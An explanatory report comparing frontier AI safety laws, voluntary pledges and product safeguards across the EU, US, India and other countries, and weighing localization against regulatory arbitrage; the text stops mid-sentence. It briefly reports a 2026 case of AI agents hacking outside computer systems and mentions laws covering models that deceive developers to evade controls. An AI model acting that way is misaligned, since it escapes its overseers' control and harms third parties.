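# How AI Companies' Safety Commitments and Safeguards Differ by Country

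## The rules AI companies face in the EU, the US, India and elsewhere

A few companies, often called frontier labs, train AI models that are among the most capable in the world. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They offer much the same models in most countries, but no worldwide law sets how safe those models must be, so a lab's obligations depend on where its users are.

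The EU has stricter rules than India for very large models, but India's rules on children's data will be stricter. A lab that offers a very large model in the EU must test it for severe risks and report serious incidents to a regulator, and it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it fails to. No Indian statute requires any of this for the same model. India's data protection law will require a parent's consent before a company handles the data of anyone under 18. In the EU, where a service relies on consent, teenagers can give it themselves from the age of 16, and member states may lower that age to 13.

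"Safety" covers two things in these laws. A safety commitment is a company's public promise, voluntary or required by law, about how it will assess or limit its models' risks. The main example is the safety framework, a document in which a company sets out which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts and who decides. A safeguard is a protection inside the product, such as a refusal, a filter, an age check or a parental control. A teenager in Pune who asks a chatbot about self-harm will encounter the chatbot's safeguards, if it has any, but will never read the company's framework.

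A company's safety commitments and its safeguards can vary by country independently of each other. A lab can publish one framework for the whole world and still leave a filter off in some countries, or it can run identical filters everywhere and publish its risk assessments only where a law requires them. To judge whether a company that does less in some country is adapting to local conditions or taking advantage of weaker law, one first has to know what the law there requires, including whether it requires documents or working protections.

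### The EU: duties for models, bans for products

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages. Every provider of a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and go into many kinds of product, has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. These rules apply wherever the provider is based, since the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers in the Union "or in a third country".

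Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could do. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training compute is a crude measure of danger, but a company can calculate it before release. A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the class, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can add models trained with less compute.

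The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the Act gives little guidance on how to do any of this. The detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as voluntary, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

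A lab that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. A lab that does not sign has the same legal duties but must prove by other means that it meets them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the evaluation group METR, quotes Commission guidelines saying that such a lab may have to compare its own measures with the Code's point by point and will probably receive more requests for information. Signing is convenient and provides some legal certainty, but not immunity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and notes that they create no presumption of conformity.

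The Code also gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must also use independent outside evaluators for a new frontier model, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

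These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), an alert from the law firm WSGR. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

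The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those with systemic-risk models got additional questions about their extra duties. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again, asking how many safety incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. According to the letter, the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, including the compute figure that determines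 whether those duties apply.

The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delays the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, education and policing. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) confirms that the rules for general-purpose models were not delayed. A companion proposal would change EU data protection law, but the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating it when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) was published.

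The Omnibus tightens the law only for products. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A company breaks the ban if it markets a system for that purpose, or if users of its ordinary image generator can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without serious technical work and the company has no reasonable safeguards to stop them. The regulation's examples of suitable safeguards include refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and channels for reporting abuse. Few laws anywhere come this close to specifying the safeguards an AI company should build. The maximum fine for breaking one of the Act's prohibitions is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the percentage for neglecting the duties on models.

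Milder product rules started on 2 August. Chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI, and generated or altered content must carry machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Generators already on sale by then had until 2 December to add the marks. With a few exceptions, the Omnibus also gives the AI Office sole charge of systems that a lab builds on its own model, so it supervises both the model and the lab's chatbot. The office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company comply with an order.

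### The US: state laws and a federal government that opposes them

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety. The binding rules come from states, and California's came first. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It has a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. A developer that has trained such a model, or begun to, must report critical safety incidents to the state and must not punish staff who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of the catastrophic risk from using its own models internally.

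California's "catastrophic risk" is narrower than its EU counterpart, "systemic risk". It refers to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's scheme also covers harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

SB 53 mostly holds companies to rules they wrote themselves. If a large developer breaks its own published framework, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to a missing document or an unreported incident. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the law into practice, that companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence and keeps the power to check. The weakness of this approach is that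 a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation may not deter a large lab. In the EU, a lab with $50 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion, as much as the maximum fines for 1,500 violations in California.

California gives AI developers 15 days to report an incident, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines an incident narrowly. It covers loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if either causes death or injury. It also covers a catastrophic risk that materializes, and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. A break-in that injures nobody can fall outside this definition. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI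 hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover a 2026 case in which OpenAI agents hacked outside computer systems. The European Commission, which uses a wider definition of a serious incident, was able to ask the companies about their incidents under the AI Act.

Analysts disagree about how many labs California's threshold covers. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, CSIS found three models above 10^26 FLOP and concluded that only OpenAI and xAI were covered. About fifteen more models fell between the EU's threshold and California's. Kodama and Chen treat Google and Anthropic as covered too. Their reading is probably better, because labs rarely publish their training compute, so outside estimates miss models, and because the statute applies as soon as a large enough training run begins.

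New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. It is stricter than SB 53 in that developers must report incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days and write more detailed frameworks. It is weaker in that legislators removed the original bill's whistleblower protections. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, SB 315, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts it as the third state to do so. Illinois went further than the other two by requiring third-party evaluation, which the industry had fought.

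All these laws broadly resemble the EU's, requiring companies to publish a framework, assess risks and report incidents. CSIS doubts that this is due to the Brussels effect, in which EU standards spread beyond the EU because companies find it cheaper to run one version everywhere. The same companies, academics and campaign groups worked on the American and European texts at roughly the same time, and the practice of setting thresholds in FLOP dates from an order that President Biden signed in 2023.

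The current federal government wants to eliminate the state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge them in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws it considers onerous. The order cannot itself repeal a state law, which would take Congress or a judge to override, and SB 53 remains in force. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill in June 2026 that would override some state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* says the draft would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models and, in exchange, require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

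US federal oversight of frontier models is largely voluntary. Five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) have agreements that let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, and an executive order of June 2026 invited companies to give the government early access. Labs also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. Export controls are binding, and the government used them in June to restrict two Anthropic models. In California, by contrast, the attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill in early December to slow AI development. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes the bill as a set of "speed limits".

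### India: no frontier law, but rules on synthetic media and children's data

India has decided against a general AI statute, at least for now. In November 2025, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the AI Governance Guidelines, which concluded that existing law could deal with most of the risks. The guidelines recommend voluntary measures, a national database of AI incidents and a method of assessing risk based on Indian conditions rather than a foreign list. They also assign work to an AI Safety Institute. The guidelines are not legally binding, and Indian law has no equivalent of the EU's duties for models with systemic risk or the framework California requires developers to publish.

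India's binding rules on AI are narrow and focus on what products do. Amendments to its information technology rules, in effect since 20 February 2026, cover "synthetically generated" material, meaning audio, images and video that a computer has made or altered to look real. A service that lets people create such material must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed a lasting trace of its origin. It must also use technical measures to stop users from making certain illegal content, including child abuse images, intimate images without consent and forged documents. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer. When a court or the government orders a platform to remove something illegal, the platform now has three hours to comply, down from thirty-six.

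A company that breaks the rules can lose its safe harbour, the immunity that protects an online service from liability for what its users post, and then has to answer for the content under other laws. The rules themselves set no fine. Losing that protection is a stronger threat to a social network than to an image generator, which makes the picture itself and so has a weaker claim to immunity.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers teenagers in more detail than any other Indian law. It defines a child as anyone under 18 and requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before processing a child's personal data. It also bans tracking children, monitoring their behaviour or targeting advertising at them, with some exemptions, including one for processing needed to confirm that a user is not a child. These rules affect the core of a chatbot company's product, because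 the personal data includes users' conversations. A Data Protection Board can fine a company up to 2 billion rupees (roughly $20 million) for breaching its duties on children. Those duties are due to take effect in May 2027, after an eighteen-month transition that began when the government issued the implementing rules in November 2025.

### The UK, China, Japan and South Korea

The UK has no law specific to frontier AI, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies. The Online Safety Act does apply to some chatbots, mainly those that search the web or let users share content with each other.

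China requires companies that offer generative AI services to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if the service could sway public opinion. Part of the assessment checks whether the service censors political content. China has also required labels on synthetic content since September 2025.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with the government and attaches no fines.

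South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026 and includes safety duties for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its fines are much smaller than the EU's, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

The position in early December 2026 was as follows.

| Jurisdiction | What is binding | On whom | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
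| EU, models | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity under the AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission, through the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU, prohibited systems | Bans on certain AI practices, since 2 December 2026 including non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | Providers and users of AI systems | AI Office for labs' own products; national authorities for most others | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
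| California | SB 53: incident reports; for large developers also a published framework | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; "large" means revenue above $500 million | Attorney general | $1 million per violation (large developers) |
| New York | RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027: framework and 72-hour incident reports | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
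| US, federal | No frontier safety statute; export controls can apply | – | – | – |
| India, synthetic media | Labels, traces of origin, blocks on illegal content, three-hour removal | Online platforms and services that generate media | IT ministry and the courts | Loss of safe harbour |
| India, children's data | Parental consent for under-18s, from May 2027 | Any company that processes their data | Data Protection Board | 2 billion rupees |
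| UK | Online Safety Act | Services in scope, including some chatbots | Ofcom, the communications regulator | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| China | Security assessment, registration, content rules, labels | Public generative AI services | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |
| Japan | Duty to cooperate with government policy | AI businesses | Central government | None |
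| South Korea | AI Basic Act: transparency and safety duties | AI businesses; safety duties above 10^26 FLOP | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

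## Localization or regulatory arbitrage: what each would predict

A company can obey all these laws and still protect users better in one country than in another. Four explanations account for most of this variation, and each predicts different evidence.

Localization means changing a commitment or safeguard to fit a local risk, language, institution or habit without lowering the protection it gives. For example, a chatbot might offer a distressed user an Indian helpline in India and a French one in France. The level of protection stays about the same across countries, and the company can name the local fact behind the change.

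Regulatory arbitrage means giving people less protection where the law requires less, even though the risk to them is no smaller. The gaps in protection then follow legal borders rather than differences in danger, and the missing safeguard usually exists already, because the company uses it in a stricter country. A lab can do this without moving its business, but writers on AI law often use the term to mean such a move. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge*, for example, describes companies that operate from permissive jurisdictions and reach restrictive ones through intermediaries.

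The Brussels effect predicts no gap between countries. After the EU acts, an EU-style protection should also appear in countries whose laws do not require it.

Compelled variation is a difference between countries that a government requires, such as through a block, a censorship rule or an export control. The difference should match the government's order in date, content and territory, and end when the order does. Companies can wrongly use this category to describe differences they chose themselves. For example, if an EU rule requires a filter only in the EU, leaving it off in Brazil is the company's own choice.

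### How companies respond to uneven rules

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government either increases enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and a company that finds the rules too costly can leave. They call one possible outcome "compliance and local adaptation". It differs from localization because companies adapt to the local law, which may fit local risks badly.

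*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage and fragmentation across countries. Companies can exploit the weaker rules if governments tolerate each other's differences, but they have to build separate products and lose economies of scale if every government insists on its own rules. Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to insist on their own rules where they care most, for instance on training data, and consider a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term. Their main example of a country inviting arbitrage is the US under President Trump, but they wrote before California, New York and Illinois enacted their frontier laws, so that example is dated.

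A related idea is "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies three tests for it: the conduct is lawful, it runs against the law's intent, and it benefits whoever does it. In one precedent the paper cites, the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, and seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that did not legally count as genetically modified. The paper found little documented avoision of the AI Act so far and relied largely on such precedents.

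Most differences between countries would fail the second test. The AI Act aims to protect people in the EU, so a lab that leaves a filter off in Brazil does not defeat the Act's purpose. Whether the lab is engaging in arbitrage depends on the risk to Brazilians, which cannot be determined from the Act.

### When strict rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the Brussels effect in an article of that name (Bradford, 2012). A later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021), lists five conditions for it. The jurisdiction needs a large consumer market, capable regulators and the political will to make strict rules. It must also regulate something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to consumers, rather than capital. Finally, companies must conclude that a single standard suits them better than a different one for each market.

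Bradford calls this last condition non-divisibility and gives it the most weight. A company's conduct can be indivisible for legal reasons, as with a global merger, which cannot go ahead in one country and fail in another. The reasons can also be technical, when a company cannot separate its service by market, or economic, when separating it would lose too much in economies of scale. Reputation can have the same effect, because some companies cannot risk letting customers think that Europeans matter more.

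People use the term "Brussels effect" loosely. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four such effects, one of which is that some EU laws apply to companies abroad. An American lab that follows the AI Act for its European customers is obeying a law that binds it. Bradford distinguishes a de jure effect, in which other governments copy EU rules, from a de facto effect, in which companies voluntarily apply EU rules outside the EU.

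There is little sign of the de jure effect in AI. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting frameworks similar to the EU's, and both drafts had stalled in the legislature. South Korea adopted the EU's risk terminology but not its heavy pre-launch checks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared the EU with nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier lab of their own. None of the nineteen legally requires developers to evaluate their models, so if people there use well-tested models, the reason is something other than domestic law.

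The de facto effect is harder to dismiss. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) examined the draft AI Act and asked when a company that stays in the EU would also sell its EU-compliant product elsewhere. A company that sells one version everywhere may lose some customers outside the EU, and it takes on compliance costs for each new market. If it sells two versions, it has to maintain both, tell customers apart and make the second one meet other countries' rules.

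Much depends on how early in production the two versions have to diverge, which Siegmann and Anderljung call early or late "forking". A rule about training data may force a company to train a second model, while other rules require only surface changes. Tesla met new European rules on driver assistance by restricting Autopilot there with a software update, without changing cars elsewhere. A company can also show a notice that users are talking to a chatbot only to Europeans, identified by IP address. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected such notice rules to have a weak effect outside Europe, and rules for products like medical devices to have a stronger one. For the large general models behind chatbots, they thought the effect would depend partly on whether compliance required changes to the initial training.

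Later critics were more doubtful. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect* was already cautious before the Act passed. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that AI differs from data protection, the usual success story. Its risks are broader and less certain, its market may not be as concentrated, and companies may want regulation because it makes customers trust their products. Crum expects regulators to watch and borrow from each other rather than follow the EU. The point about concentration is weak for frontier labs, which are few. A stronger point is that the Act is mostly procedural, so a company could assess and document risks worldwide without adding any filters anywhere.

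On the other side, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their disclosures have headquarters outside the EU. This is evidence that companies are paying attention, but many of them presumably sell in the EU and have to comply there anyway. The finding is not evidence of what they do for customers elsewhere.

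### A small model of the choice

Suppose a company sells a chatbot in one strict market, where the law requires a safeguard, and two laxer markets without that requirement. Extending the safeguard to the laxer markets would reduce revenue by 4 units in one and 2 in the other, or 6 in total. If a separate version without the safeguard costs 10 units to build and maintain, the company applies the safeguard everywhere. If switching the safeguard on by location costs only 1 unit, the company applies it only in the strict market.

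The company's third choice is to withhold the product from the strict market. Whether it does so depends on the profit it would make there after paying to comply. The table gives the company's net gain from each choice, compared with selling only in the laxer markets without the safeguard.

| Profit in the strict market | Cost of splitting | Safeguard everywhere | Split | Withhold | Best choice |
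|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 (separate version) | 14 | 10 | 0 | Safeguard everywhere |
| 20 | 1 (geoblock) | 14 | 19 | 0 | Split |
| 3 | 10 (separate version) | −3 | −7 | 0 | Withhold |
| 3 | 1 (geoblock) | −3 | 2 | 0 | Split |

If geoblocking is cheap, the company no longer has a reason to protect users in the laxer markets, but it can also keep the product available in the strict one. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. In the model's terms, that uncertainty lowers the profit the companies expect from the strict market.

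One country's law can also protect people in another. Suppose a company would save 6 by leaving a safeguard out in two laxer markets, and a separate version for them costs 5. The company will release the separate version. If the larger of the two markets then passes the strict law, a separate version saves only 2, so the company extends the safeguard to the last market as well. If the company can instead separate the markets with a geoblock that costs 1, it will still leave the safeguard out in the last market, and users there gain nothing from their neighbour's law.

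Public criticism also affects the calculation. If accusations of a double standard would cost the company 6, even the geoblock would cost 7 in total, so the company would apply the safeguard everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung thought AI companies were especially exposed to such criticism from the press and their own staff. The company may also have misjudged the 4 and the 2. If customers like the safeguard, extending it costs nothing, and the company has no reason to vary it by country.

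The model leaves out motive and the size of the risk. It can predict that a company will vary its safety practices by country, but not whether the reason is regulatory arbitrage or a sensible response to lower risk in some markets.

### Why training stays uniform and settings split

Training is the earliest stage at which a lab could vary its safeguards by country, and the most expensive. To offer a model with weaker safeguards in countries with laxer rules, a lab would have to train and test a second model, or at least retrain part of the first. Security is even harder to vary by country. Someone who steals a model's weights has the model that everyone uses, so a lab cannot protect the weights for Europeans alone.

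Company-wide documents tend to be uniform for a similar reason. A safety framework governs decisions a lab makes once per model, such as whether the model is safe to release. A second framework would be easy to write, but following it would mean running two decision processes for one model. Any journalist could also compare the two texts.

Scholars disagree, however, about reports to regulators, and Schwab and colleagues summarize the two positions. Joel Christoph argues that compliance with AI law can be split by market, unlike compliance with EU data protection law, which required companies to rebuild their data systems and left them little reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere. An AI lab can use the same trained model everywhere but vary the paperwork, giving Europeans full documentation and everyone else the legal minimum. Iradukunda argues that the EU's Code of Practice becomes a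 global baseline for its signatories, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customizing models for each market would cost too much.

Both explanations can be right, because testing a model and reporting the results are separate acts. A lab that tests whether its model can help someone build a weapon has also tested the model Indians use, but it can send the results only to EU regulators. *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (Christoph, 2026) describes a compliance team choosing between a package of evidence for Europe alone and one that other regulators could use too. Indian users may benefit from the tests even if the package is only for Europe, but their government then has less evidence to check.

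Product settings are the last stage at which a company can split its product by country. It can often change a filter, an age limit or a default for one country without changing the model, as xAI did when it geoblocked some of the image tools of its chatbot Grok. Extending software to another country is usually cheap, except when safeguards depend on human labour. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report that put the number of Facebook's content moderators between 15,000 and 35,000, and such numbers grow with the user base. A lab that has people review conversations about self-harm would need more reviewers, with more languages, for every market it added, which gives it a reason to provide this review only in countries that require it.

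### Five questions to ask about a difference

Cost can explain why a difference between countries is likely, but deciding whether it is localization or regulatory arbitrage takes evidence about the particular case. Five questions help distinguish the two.

| Question | Localization | Regulatory arbitrage | Brussels effect | Compelled variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does protection go up or down? | Stays about level | Lower where the law is weaker | Rises everywhere | Either, depending on the order |
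| Does the company document a local reason? | Yes, a specific one | No, or a vague one | It needs none | It can cite the order |
| Did the change follow a regulator's action? | Not necessarily | Often, and only in that regulator's territory | Yes, in the EU, then spread | Yes |
| Does it exceed what the law requires? | Often | No | Yes, outside the EU | No |
| Does the same risk exist where the protection is missing? | No, or something else covers it | Yes | Nothing is missing | Possibly |

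More restriction does not always mean more protection. A filter that blocks political criticism doesn't make users safer, and a strict filter on sexual content may keep a teenager from accurate health advice. An age check can protect children while making adults hand over identity documents. Protection can therefore increase in one respect and decrease in another, which a single overall verdict would obscure.

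Companies can write a local reason for a change after making it, so a reason is better evidence of localization if it predates the change and refers to something checkable, such as a survey of how families in that country share phones. A company that publishes no reason may still have studied the market carefully.

The timing of a release can mislead in several ways. A company may spend months building a feature and happen to release it a week after a regulator's letter, or it may act before a law takes effect because it knows the law is coming. Staged launches cause a more common mistake. If a company introduces parental controls in the US in September and in India in December, anyone comparing the two countries in October will see a difference that lasts only until December. The remedy is to compare them again later and check whether the company announced a launch date and kept it. A launch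 that is still "coming soon" after two years counts as a real difference between the countries.

A company may go beyond the law out of self-interest, either because one version is cheaper or because it wants to persuade a government that legislation is unnecessary. Doing exactly what the law requires doesn't prove neutrality either. Lancieri and colleagues stress that companies try to shape the rules they then follow, and a law is not an independent standard for a lab that lobbied to keep it weak. Even a worldwide safeguard that matches an EU rule may have another origin. California passed a law in 2018 requiring some online bots to identify themselves, so a chatbot notice shown everywhere could be due as much to California law as to EU law.

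The question about risk matters most for a charge of arbitrage and is the hardest to answer. A country may have few reported harms because few people are harmed or because nobody records them. Schwab and colleagues found that reporting duties in the jurisdictions they mapped rely on channels borrowed from other areas of regulation, which were not designed to catch failures of general-purpose models. Where a protection is missing and records are poor, it makes more sense to ask whether the harm depends on anything local. A fake nude image can humiliate someone in any country, so a company that protects people against such images in only some countries should have to explain why people elsewhere need that protection less.

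## Which pledges companies signed in which countries

Between July 2023 and September 2026, AI companies signed six prominent sets of safety promises: two at the White House, one at a summit in Seoul, one in China, one with the EU and one in New Delhi. The promises and the signers differ, so a company's signatures quickly show whether it has committed to more in some countries than in others. A company that didn't sign in one country may still offer the same protection there, because most of these promises concern models, and labs offer much the same models everywhere.

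A regulator oversees only one of the six pledges, the EU's Code of Practice. No authority can fine a company simply for breaking one of the other five.

### From the White House to Seoul

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and to let outsiders do the same. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft and encourage outsiders to report flaws. The other four commitments were to help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what models can and cannot do, study risks to society,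 and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only models stronger than existing ones. In July 2023, this meant stronger than any model in the industry, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. By September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead compared new models with each company's own best model. Without that change, a newcomer whose models never surpassed GPT-4 would have promised very little.

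Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists among the signers Amazon and Microsoft from the United States, Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. Four more companies (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

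The Seoul text repeats most of the 2023 list as good practice and adds a procedure. A signer assesses a model's severe risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds above which those risks would be intolerable and explains how it will stay below them. If it can't keep the risks below them, it must not develop or deploy the model. Longterm Wiki includes this last promise in its summary of the British announcement, and the 2023 commitments have no equivalent. Signers also agreed to publish all this in a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

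However, each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them, even after reaching them. A company that sets a threshold very high can keep its promise while its models become quite dangerous.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the AI Safety Commitments organized by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with official ties. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, secure their data and infrastructure, disclose more about their safety practices and research frontier risks. Much of this overlaps with the 2023 White House commitments, but it lacks the risk thresholds in the Seoul commitments. The alliance cannot fine signers, but their public chatbots must still pass China's security assessments.

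Of the later pledges, the safety chapter of the EU's Code is the most similar to the Seoul pledge. A company that signs it writes a framework, decides in advance how much systemic risk is acceptable, and proceeds with a model only if the risk stays within that limit. The company has less freedom than a Seoul signer because it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control of the model; and harmful manipulation. It must also give its framework to the AI Office, which can question it.

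### What companies promised in New Delhi

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, companies agreed to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, they promised to publish, by the next summit, anonymized and aggregated findings on how people use AI, and to improve how they evaluate their models across languages, cultures and local uses. They can report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire for AI developers. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) notes that signers have flexibility in which tools and evaluation methods they use.

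Neither promise involves risk thresholds or holding back a model, but Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) covered them under the heading "A pair of safety commitments". A company could keep the language promise by checking whether its model answers farming questions well in Marathi, without checking whether it still refuses dangerous requests in that language.

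The New Delhi commitments differ from Seoul's partly because the host governments had different priorities. The UK, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, had started the summit series at Bletchley Park in 2023 to discuss the gravest risks from AI. Singh et al., in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, describe a shift from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) notes that safety was not a core theme of India's summit. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wanted the usage data to inform policy on jobs and other issues, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

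The companies' omissions show their preferences. Their two promises include no technology transfer, which ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, lists among the concerns India raised on behalf of poorer countries. The promises do include work that some signers had already begun. Anthropic had been publishing anonymized statistics on the use of its chatbot Claude since February 2025, and OpenAI had released IndQA, a test of how well models handle Indian languages and culture, in November 2025.

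The Seoul pledge also followed existing practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks with risk thresholds before that summit, though Google DeepMind published its framework just four days before. In both places, the pledge seems to reflect what the host wanted and the leading labs were already willing to do. The Seoul pledge meant more new work for the other signers, most of which had no framework at the time.

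The Seoul commitments remained in place after the New Delhi summit. Seven of the eleven companies that The Asia Group names as signing in New Delhi had also signed in Seoul, and their Seoul promises about thresholds cover the models that Indians use. The other four are Indian developers, including Sarvam AI, which launched a model with 105 billion parameters at the summit. The lack of thresholds in the New Delhi commitments therefore affects Indians mainly when they use Indian models, which are probably less capable than the American ones and so less likely to pose severe risks.

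The promise on languages is a reasonable example of localization because it reflects a verifiable local fact, that India has 22 officially recognized languages, and because testing in more of them doesn't weaken any protections.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers of controls:

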